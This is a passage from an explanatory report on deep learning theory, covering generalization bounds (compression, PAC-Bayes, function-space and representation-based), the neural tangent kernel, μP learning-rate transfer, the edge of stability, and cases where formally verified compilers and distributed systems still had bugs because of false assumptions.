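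The experiment is consistent with the VC theorem, since a gap of 90 points is well within the limit of 450. It also doesn't show that networks generalize for no reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists what an informative bound can still be based on, including the size of the trained weights, how far they can be compressed, and the structure of the data.

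### When more data makes a bound worse

Theorists responded by deriving bounds only for networks with properties that SGD tends to produce, such as weights close to their starting values, instead of for every network with a given design. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated two of these bounds on networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error to less than a third and makes the bound more than six times as large. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values on larger training sets. SGD used one example at a time in this experiment, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

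Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that uniform convergence itself can be at fault, using an artificial problem with two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same center. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on up to about 65,000 points, and its error on new points was small and fell as the training set grew. Next they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points.

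This happens because the boundary the network learns bulges around each training point. A new random point in 1,000 dimensions almost never lands in a bulge, so the true error stays low. Uniform convergence requires a collection of samples, with total probability 1 − δ, on which every network that training might produce has a sample error close to its true error. Sets of altered points have exactly the same distribution as fresh training sets, so the collection must include some of them. It therefore contains a sample on which some network with a tiny true error ε gets every point wrong, and the bound on the gap between the two errors must be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only networks that SGD produces, all with low true error.

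Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for a linear classifier, but their argument for the spheres depends on their measurement that the network misclassified the altered points. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result does not contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Learning a class reliably under every distribution requires uniform convergence, but one algorithm can do well on one distribution without it.

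In the linear example, most of the weights contain only noise from the training set. Setting those weights to zero gives a classifier that is just as useful and has a good bound. The bound applies only to this modified classifier, and most of the tight bounds researchers have found since are limited in the same way.

### Bounds based on description length

A compression bound treats the classifiers in a class unequally. It takes four steps:

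1. Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives every possible classifier a description in binary digits.
2. Give each classifier a share of the permitted failure probability δ. One with a description of C bits gets 2^(−C)·δ. In a suitable code, the shares add up to no more than δ.
3. Apply the coin-tossing formula to each classifier, with its own share in place of δ.
4. Train a network by any method, compress it, measure the compressed network's training error, and add the gap for its length.

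The third step turns ln(1/δ) into C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ), so the gap is at most

√((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

In practice the formula also includes a small extra term, 2·ln C, because a description must show where it ends. If every classifier in a finite class receives the same share, the result is the standard textbook bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. The formula improves on that bound only by giving larger shares to the classifiers that training is likely to pick. A badly chosen code makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data.

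PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this to a network whose weights vary at random. The prior, P, is a probability distribution over the weights that is fixed before training, and training produces another distribution, Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), replaces the description length. It is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and grows as training specifies the weights more precisely or moves them to values that were unlikely under P. If a weight can vary widely without harming accuracy, Q can give it a wide spread, which adds little to the divergence.

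A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits without compression. With 50,000 examples, the formula then gives a bound of about 15 on the gap, which is worse than the 4.5 from the VC dimension. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require compressing the network to about 1,400 bits.

### From handwritten digits to language models

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained error bounds below 100% for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. They did this by searching for a distribution over networks that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used ordinary compression software to obtain bounds for networks of practical size. They called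 their bounds "far from tight" and estimated that a tight bound would need about ten times more compression. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later trained randomized networks to have low bounds. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues found better ways to compress networks.

The table gives their results on MNIST, as collected in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

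| Bound | Test error | Limit on true error | Network it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | about 2.5% | about 17% | Randomized |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | about 1% | about 46% | Compressed |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Randomized |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | about 1% | 11.6% | Compressed |

CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset, and sources give different values for Lotfi and colleagues' error bound on it. Göring and colleagues list 58.2%, while Wilson quotes 16.6%. The lower figure probably comes from using part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound.

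Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the method to a language model with four billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B. In this kind of training, the model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and the training method makes rewarded answers more likely. The base model existed before this training, so the description needs to cover only the update, meaning the change in the weights. If C is the length of the update in bits, m the number of training prompts and n the number of answers sampled for each prompt, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's true accuracy falls short of its measured accuracy by at most

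(1 + 1/√n)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m))

For an update of 100 bits, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the three terms in the inner brackets are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which add up to 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064. If n is large, the factor in front is close to 1, so the gap is at most about 6.4 percentage points. For an update of 10^10 bits, the same calculation gives 589, or 58,900 points.

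Small updates are therefore essential. Zhu and colleagues trained a "teacher" in the usual way, trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and then rounded each number to one of five values. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update took less than a kilobyte. The last column below shows the gap calculated from their formula with 64 answers per prompt, plus 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 prompts.

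| Task | Training prompts | Update in bits | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

Zhu and colleagues report that their bounds lie within 6 to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. That entire range comes from the allowance calculated in the theorem, not from comparing the bound with a separate test. The guaranteed accuracy still exceeds the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the training must have taught the student something that carries over to new prompts.

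The guarantee covers the compressed student, not the more accurate teacher. It also covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, while many safety questions concern behavior outside that distribution. The proof also assumes that the base model does not depend on the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues used public collections, including one from 2018. If Qwen's developers had trained the base model on some of the same questions, that assumption would be false, and users could not check this without knowing the developers' training data.

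Someone who only wants a guarantee can get one more easily by keeping 4,096 prompts out of training and testing the finished model on them. The coin-tossing formula then limits the gap to about two points, and it applies to the teacher as well as the student. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, accept that held-out data can always provide a bound, but object that this gives little insight into why a model generalizes. They think a good theory should predict behavior under many conditions and help people design better systems.

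### Whether bounds rank networks correctly

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than a dozen proposed measures across many trained networks. According to Gastpar and colleagues, the experiments showed that none was uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution.

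Gastpar and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no formula that uses only the training set and the classifier can reliably estimate true error. Suppose the classifiers in a class can label d examples in every possible way, and the training set contains at most half of those examples. Two distributions can give the training examples the same labels but give many of the remaining examples different ones. If an algorithm returns the same classifier in both cases, its true error may be low in one and high in the other. Such a formula gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. In the general theorem, any such formula is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

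Taking the training algorithm into account helps only partly. Parity functions compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a binary string is odd. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn a suitable set of these functions, no bound for it can be within 25 percentage points of the true error on every distribution. This does not rule out tight bounds for photographs or English text, because these are not typical of all possible distributions. But a tight bound needs an assumption about the data, the algorithm or both, and Gastpar and colleagues argue that many published bounds lack one.

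Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested rankings more directly. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. They paid particular attention to the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from the network's input to its output. Researchers often regard it as the best of the measures based on weight size.

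With SGD (using momentum) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When Zhang and Louis replaced SGD with Adam, another common optimizer, the path norm was near 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error barely differed between the three settings. In another experiment, they gave the network a growing share of wrong labels, which makes the task harder. Changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the direction in which the path norm moved.

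One cause is that many modern networks rescale their internal values, so multiplying most of the weights by ten can leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis proved that two training runs can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights in one grow enormously. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then differ between two networks that behave identically. One defense of these measures is that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimizer, because that choice affects generalization. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where the choice also changes the predictions.

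A leading PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but it had nearly the same value for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, even though the error differs greatly between them.

### The function-space bound

Zhang and Louis had better results with a bound that ignores the trained weights. It uses the probability P that a network with random weights happens to label the whole training set correctly. Leaving out some small terms, the limit on the error is

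1 − P^(1/m)

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples with two possible labels. If random weights fit them with probability 2^(−1,000), the bound on the error is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or 6.7%. For random labels, this probability averages 2^(−10,000) over all labelings, which gives a bound of 50%, the same error as guessing. The bound is therefore low only when the network's design favors functions that suit the data. In the experiments, the bound ranked the three image collections correctly by difficulty and tracked how the error fell with more data.

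The bound has serious limits, most of which Zhang and Louis point out. They estimated P with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that certain networks approach as their width grows without limit, so the result cannot reflect the choice of optimizer or the features that a network of finite width learns from data. The bound applies to the error of a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the training set, not to the error of the trained network. The tests used only two-class versions of the data. Louis also helped develop the bound, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

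### Whether older theory was enough

Wilson argues that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization, because PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already covered it. To show that models other than neural networks can also memorize noise, Wilson uses a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and penalizes the higher powers more heavily. This model finds a simple curve when the data points lie near one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A flexible model can therefore generalize well if it is biased toward simple solutions and uses its full flexibility only when simpler solutions don't fit the data.

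Zhang, Bengio and their colleagues later proposed that any explanation must, at minimum, give different results for real and random labels. Compression bounds meet this requirement. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a description of a network that reproduces them all cannot reliably be much shorter than that. For a description of that length, the compression formula gives a gap of at least 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. For real labels, Lotfi and colleagues found networks with descriptions short enough to give informative bounds. Wilson is therefore right that good generalization by huge networks never contradicted the older theorems. Those who thought it did had relied on the number of parameters, which these bounds do not use.

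A bound can be consistent with how networks behave without explaining it. Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues claimed that compression alone explains many generalization properties. Zhang and Louis split the Lotfi group's bound into its two parts. The description-length part hardly changed as the training set grew, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The other part, the compressed network's training error, was large and closely followed its test error. The original networks have almost no training error, so much of what the bound captures is error added by compression.

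The theorem also does not predict that training will find a network that fits the data and has a short description. It guarantees only that such a network will generalize. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks are easier to compress after training, and calls the reason "a fascinating open question." Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of one trained model, without a theorem connecting that simplicity to generalization. Compression bounds do not supply this connection, though they may appear to, because they hold for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives the shortest descriptions to absurd classifiers. A useful bound also requires that classifiers with short descriptions in the chosen code suit real data, and the theorem does not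 explain why they do.

### Bounds based on representations

Some recent bounds cover the original network. In 2026 Mathieu Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 at 17.4%, when its test error was 5.8%. They did this by training a second model that is easier to bound and measuring how often the two disagreed. The same year, Göring and colleagues published a method that doesn't use compression or the size of the weights.

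Their method uses the network's representation of each image, the list of numbers that enters its last layer. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they find the training images with the most similar representations and predict the commonest label among them. The limit on the final network's error is the sum of three measured rates, each with an allowance for chance:

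- how often this nearest-neighbor prediction is wrong
- how often it differs from the prediction of the network trained on four parts
- how often that network differs from the final one, trained on all five

For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With the allowances, the limit was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the limit was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. Both figures were much higher for other networks. A small vision transformer had a limit of 99.3% and a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100, and a simple fully connected network had a limit of 95.5% and a test error of 44.6% on CIFAR-10.

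The proof is short because it relies on held-out data, as Göring and colleagues acknowledge. It is also needlessly indirect, since they have the labels for the fifth part of the data and could count the network's mistakes there. Whenever the network is wrong, either the nearest-neighbor prediction is wrong too or the two predictions differ, so the sum of the first two rates is at least the error rate from a direct count. An ordinary test gives a better guarantee. With 10,000 test images and an error of 4.3%, the coin-tossing formula limits the true error to about 5.5%, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

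The separate rates are more useful for finding what went wrong. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, all three were high, at 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, so its representations grouped the classes poorly and its predictions depended heavily on which images it had trained on. To test whether the grouping itself matters, Göring and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes images of the same class apart in the representation. On photographs of house numbers, the networks still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images fell toward the 10% expected from guessing. The penalty may have disrupted the networks in other ways, but changing a proposed cause gives stronger evidence than a correlation across trained networks.

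## Infinite-width limits and step-size rules: predicting how neural networks train

Generalization bounds apply to networks after training. Theorists have also tried to predict training itself: whether it will fit the data, how far the weights will move, and how large a step is safe. Much of this work studies networks as their width, the number of units in each hidden layer, grows without limit. One infinite-width limit poorly describes the networks people use, but another, with different scaling, helps developers train large language models.

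Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss (a measure of error on the training data) rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, or step size, η, scales the gradient to set how far the weights move.

### The neural tangent kernel

A network with one hidden layer of m units can compute

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ a_r·max(w_r·x, 0)

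where each unit r has its own list of weights w_r, and a_r is either +1 or −1. At the start the m random terms largely cancel, and the factor 1/√m keeps their sum at a moderate size.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If each of the m units shifts its weights by a small amount s in the helpful direction, the effects add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by about m·s/√m = √m·s. A shift of 1/√m is therefore enough, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million, while the weights start out around 1. As the network gets wider, each weight moves less to produce the same change in output.

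Over such short distances, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so its gradient with respect to them hardly changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the consequences for networks with any number of layers. Their kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients at inputs x and x′. It measures how much a training step that corrects the answer for x′ also changes the answer for x. They proved that at infinite width this kernel does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. The network then acts like a kernel method, an older and much simpler kind of model that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

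A fixed kernel also leads to a guarantee that training will succeed. If H is the table of kernel values for all pairs of the n training examples, and the steps are very small, the errors shrink at a rate equal to H times the errors. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that for the network above, with probability at least 1 − δ,

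squared error at time t ≤ e^(−λ₀t) · (squared error at the start)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width table. It is positive if no two training inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets. The theorem also requires a width of at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

This guarantee covers random labels as well as real ones, so it offers an explanation for the memorization that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had observed. But for their 50,000 images, with δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the formula requires at least 2 × 10^33 hidden units (since λ₀ cannot exceed 1/2). Their networks had fewer than two million parameters. Du and colleagues expected a more careful proof to reduce the requirement.

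### Networks that outperform their kernels

Practical networks do not seem to behave like their kernels, since two networks became much less accurate when trained to do so. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with "lazy" training, where the weights barely move and a network behaves approximately like its kernel. A widened VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

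These gaps exaggerate the kernel's weakness, because the lazy networks reached only 55 to 61% even on the training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties in training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem by calculating the infinite-width kernel exactly. Its best kernel reached 77%, only five or six points below the matching finite network, though the comparison left out several techniques that normally improve networks. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020), kernels beat fully connected finite networks, the simplest type, but lost to convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time.

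A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, since the ranking may change with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022) therefore measured how quickly test error falls as the training set size n grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and fitted its test error to a curve proportional to n^(−β). They did the same for the infinite-width kernel and for the finite network's kernel at the start of training. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

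| Model | Exponent β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Finite-width kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues made it four times narrower or 16 times wider. Its kernel also continued to improve for most of training, whereas the theory treats the kernel as fixed. The network was learning features, meaning its hidden units were adapting to patterns in the images.

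In another experiment, they held the training set at 1,000 images of house numbers and increased the width to 4,096. The network first improved and then got worse, approaching the accuracy of the infinite-width kernel. The theorem was right about very wide networks, but people had no reason to use them. Its precondition, which users can check, is that the width far exceeds the number of training examples. In practice, the width is usually far smaller.

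### Maximal update parametrization

Width alone does not make a network lazy. Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the output, and that even a small network becomes lazy if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant. In the formula for f(x), replacing 1/√m with 1/m has the opposite effect. If every unit shifts its weights by s, the output now changes by m·s/m = s. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a shift of about 1 at any width, and the hidden units must change substantially. (The learning rate has to grow with m, to make up for the smaller gradients.)

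In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks. They considered rules that multiply each layer's starting weights and learning rate by some power of the width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if training under a rule neither blows up nor leaves the network unchanged, the rule leads to a limit in which the features either stay frozen, as with the neural tangent kernel, or evolve. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization, or μP, makes the features in every layer change as much as possible without blowing up.

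Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step. A unit with d inputs sums d products of inputs and weights. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the weight changes line up with them, one step changes the sum by about η·d. With η = 0.001, that change is 1 at a width of 1,000 but 10 at a width of 10,000. Keeping it constant requires a learning rate proportional to 1/d, which is the μP rule for hidden layers given in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Standard practice used a single learning rate without this factor, so developers had to search for a new best value at every width.

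With the factor in place, the best base rate should stay about the same as the network grows, so developers can look for it on a small model. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell with width under the standard rule but hardly changed under μP. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's training run, and the large model beat the published scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. This showed that the settings were good, but finding out whether they were the best possible would have required the search on the large model that the method was meant to avoid.

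### Where the transfer holds and breaks

Yang and colleagues developed a theory of the limit and found experimental support for it, but had no general proof that the best learning rate stabilizes at practical widths. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives a proof for linear networks, which have several layers but compute only linear functions of their input. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the general case as open. It notes that under μP the largest terms in the training equations do not depend on width, but smaller terms do, and their effects can accumulate over a long training run.

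Some of the reported failures concern long runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recent studies found the transfer works mainly early in training. To extend it later into training, developers also have to adjust the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

Other failures depend on the design of the network. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no learning-rate transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights and internal signals at a fixed length. A new scaling rule for nGPT restored transfer almost perfectly. A large 2024 study, cited in the same paper, questioned whether weight changes line up with the incoming signals as μP assumes. If they do not, the sum in the Adam example grows only as √d, and the learning rate can fall more slowly. The rule from that study worked at least as well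 as μP. Researchers also disagree about whether learning rates transfer between networks of different depths.

Physicists used μP in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) to train networks that approximate particle physics calculations. μP helped them scale up, but they saw "a clear instability" when they transferred the learning rate to large networks. They also say it has been proved that the best learning rate stays constant as networks grow, which overstates what theorists had established.

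### Why one limit predicted better

The neural tangent kernel and μP both describe infinitely wide networks, and practical networks are far from that limit. Any difference in how well they predict training therefore cannot be explained by one meeting this assumption and the other failing to. Simon and colleagues point out that developers use μP at widths much smaller than their datasets, so the asymptotic theory does not fully account for its success.

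The kernel limit removes feature learning, which practical networks rely on, so making a network wide enough for the theory to apply also made it perform worse. μP, by contrast, keeps feature learning, so a finite network can roughly approximate its limit. Simon and colleagues call the general form of this idea the Discretization Hypothesis: most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They would abandon the hypothesis if someone found a general benefit of finite size that could not be had any other way. The house-number experiment does not show such a benefit, because finite width only restored the feature learning that the kernel scaling had removed.

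The kernel theory is meant to give the whole function that a trained network computes, while μP is mostly used to predict the best learning rate. The loss usually changes little near that rate, so an approximate prediction is good enough. Developers can also test the prediction cheaply by training a few small networks of different widths and checking whether the best rate changes. This test would have exposed the problem with nGPT before anyone paid for a large run. It could still miss an instability that appears only at large sizes, or an effect that builds up over a longer run.

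### The edge of stability

μP predicts how the best learning rate changes with width, but not what it is. An older theory of optimization gives an upper limit. Take a loss with a single weight w and constant curvature h:

L(w) = (h/2)·w²

The gradient is h·w, so one step of gradient descent replaces w with w − η·h·w = (1 − ηh)·w. The weight shrinks toward the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η means η < 2/h. If h is 10, the learning rate must be below 0.2. Starting from w = 1, a rate of 0.15 moves w to −0.5 and then 0.25. A rate of 0.25 moves it to −1.5, 2.25 and then −3.375, and the loss more than doubles at every step.

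With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and the largest value is called the sharpness. A standard theorem states that if the sharpness never exceeds S, each step lowers the loss by at least

η·(1 − ηS/2)·|g|²

where |g| is the length of the gradient. The guarantee requires η < 2/S.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of neural networks during training with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the gradient from the whole training set at every step. The sharpness typically rose to 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. From then on, the loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. Cohen's team called this regime the edge of stability.

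The theorem's precondition thus fails for much of an ordinary run of full-batch gradient descent, yet training continues. A smaller learning rate restores the precondition only temporarily, because the sharpness then rises further. It levels off near 200 at η = 0.01 and can climb to 400 at η = 0.005. Even if someone measured the sharpness at the start and chose a learning rate safely below the threshold, rising sharpness would lower the threshold to that rate unless training finished first. This failure is harder to foresee than the one in the kernel theory, because the curvature that the network reaches depends on the learning rate.

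Crossing the threshold would be disastrous if the curvature were constant, as it is in the one-weight example. In a network it varies, and Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 how this prevents divergence. Suppose the loss includes a term ½·h(v)·u², where u is a steep direction and v is another weight that affects how steep it is. Training proceeds in a cycle:

1. The curvature h(v) rises above 2/η, and u begins to swing back and forth with growing size.
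2. The gradient for v contains the term ½·h′(v)·u², so larger swings push v harder toward lower curvature.
3. The curvature drops below 2/η, and the swings die down.
4. Without the swings, the curvature starts to rise again.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) introduced the "central flows" account, which averages over the swings to get a smooth path that follows the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty is just strong enough to stop the sharpness from rising past 2/η, so the learning rate η affects where training goes as well as how fast. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted paths closely match those of realistic networks for several full-batch optimizers.

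The account has two large gaps. Most developers train on small batches, as in SGD, but theorists have comparable descriptions of small-batch training only in more specialized settings. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place. Work on the theory was still under way in November 2026, when *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* appeared.

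### From bounds to tested predictions

Simon and colleagues regard μP and central flows as parts of an emerging science they call learning mechanics. Like physicists, they prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they want experiments to check every major claim. They concede that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning. They base their case on a growing number of regularities simple enough to explain, including the edge of stability and the smooth fall in a model's loss as its size, data and computing increase. Jacot and Cohen are among the paper's 14 authors, so some of the evidence comes from their own work.

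The LessWrong post *Quick paper review* finds the argument for some kind of theory stronger than the argument that it will be useful. The reviewer objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew, and has "yielded little practical fruit" apart from scaling rules such as μP. The reviewer argues that even those rules could have come from experiments or simple toy models, and engineers who train language models say the academic theory has not helped them.

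The derivation for Adam above supports part of this objection, since it takes only a few lines and no infinite limits. But it assumes that weight changes line up with the signals, and it does not show whether other scalings would also work. Yang and Hu's classification does show this for a broad family of rules. The complaint about explaining known facts applies better to the edge of stability, which researchers measured before they could explain it, than to μP, where the theory came before the 6.7-billion-parameter test.

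The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics describes only coarse averages, such as the loss and the sharpness. Even if it succeeds completely, it will not identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so the reviewer does not expect it to become a rigorous tool for auditing models.

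## Verified software, verified networks and security proofs: where the assumptions failed

A theorem about speed or accuracy can be useful even when its predictions are only roughly right. But a theorem that a program is correct, or that a signature scheme is secure, is supposed to rule out every failure, so a single counterexample matters. People have found bugs in, and attacks on, systems with such proofs, usually because something the proof assumed was false.

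### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. The developers then prove that a mathematical model of the program meets the specification on every input, and a proof checker such as Lean or Coq confirms each step. Whether the result also holds on a real machine depends on the trusted base, the things the proof assumes, which usually include the correctness of the checker, the operating system and the hardware, and the accuracy of the model.

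A specification can be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A correctness argument can fail in practice because its model of the machine is too simple. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle position, (low + high)/2. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* gave an argument that this method is correct, and Java's library used the same calculation for years. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the calculation fails on arrays of more than about a billion items. The argument treated low + high as an ordinary whole number, but in Java's 32-bit integers a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps around to a negative number.

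### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so its bugs can break programs that are themselves correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs. Their generator, Csmith, avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

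Three years of testing found more than 325 new compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every tested compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Of the GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle end, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve the program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover. For example, CompCert gave the wrong answer when a program compared −1 with a certain logical expression, because it treated the comparison as unsigned. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction's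 16-bit field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers they tested, but not in CompCert. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing it, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the verified part is correct, but only for the kinds of program that Csmith generated, which had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

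CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to the type conversions that had caused trouble. Testing also improved the unverified compilers. On Csmith's programs, LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors fell from 0.25% in version 2.6 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Part of the drop came from developers fixing the bugs Csmith had found, so the drop probably overstates the improvement on other programs.

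### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, which may lose, delay or duplicate their messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in three places, each of which corresponds to a different assumption:

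- The specification, which the proof assumes to describe what users need. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of whether a system must carry out a repeated request at most once. If the specification is silent on this, a system that charges a customer twice can still meet it.
- The shim layer, a layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proof assumes that it behaves like the model. If the model's network never duplicates a message but the real one does, the theorem no longer applies.
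- The auxiliary tools that build the system and run the proof checker. A script that mistakes a crash of the checker for success, for example, would report a proof that does not exist.

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the researchers looked for such bugs for more than eight months. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, pointed this out because the bug count alone could mislead. Fonseca and colleagues also found protocol bugs among the known bugs in unverified distributed systems. Jones (2017) replied on the same list that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. Neither study makes that comparison, so they show that proofs removed the bugs they covered but not that proofs were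 the cheapest way to remove them.

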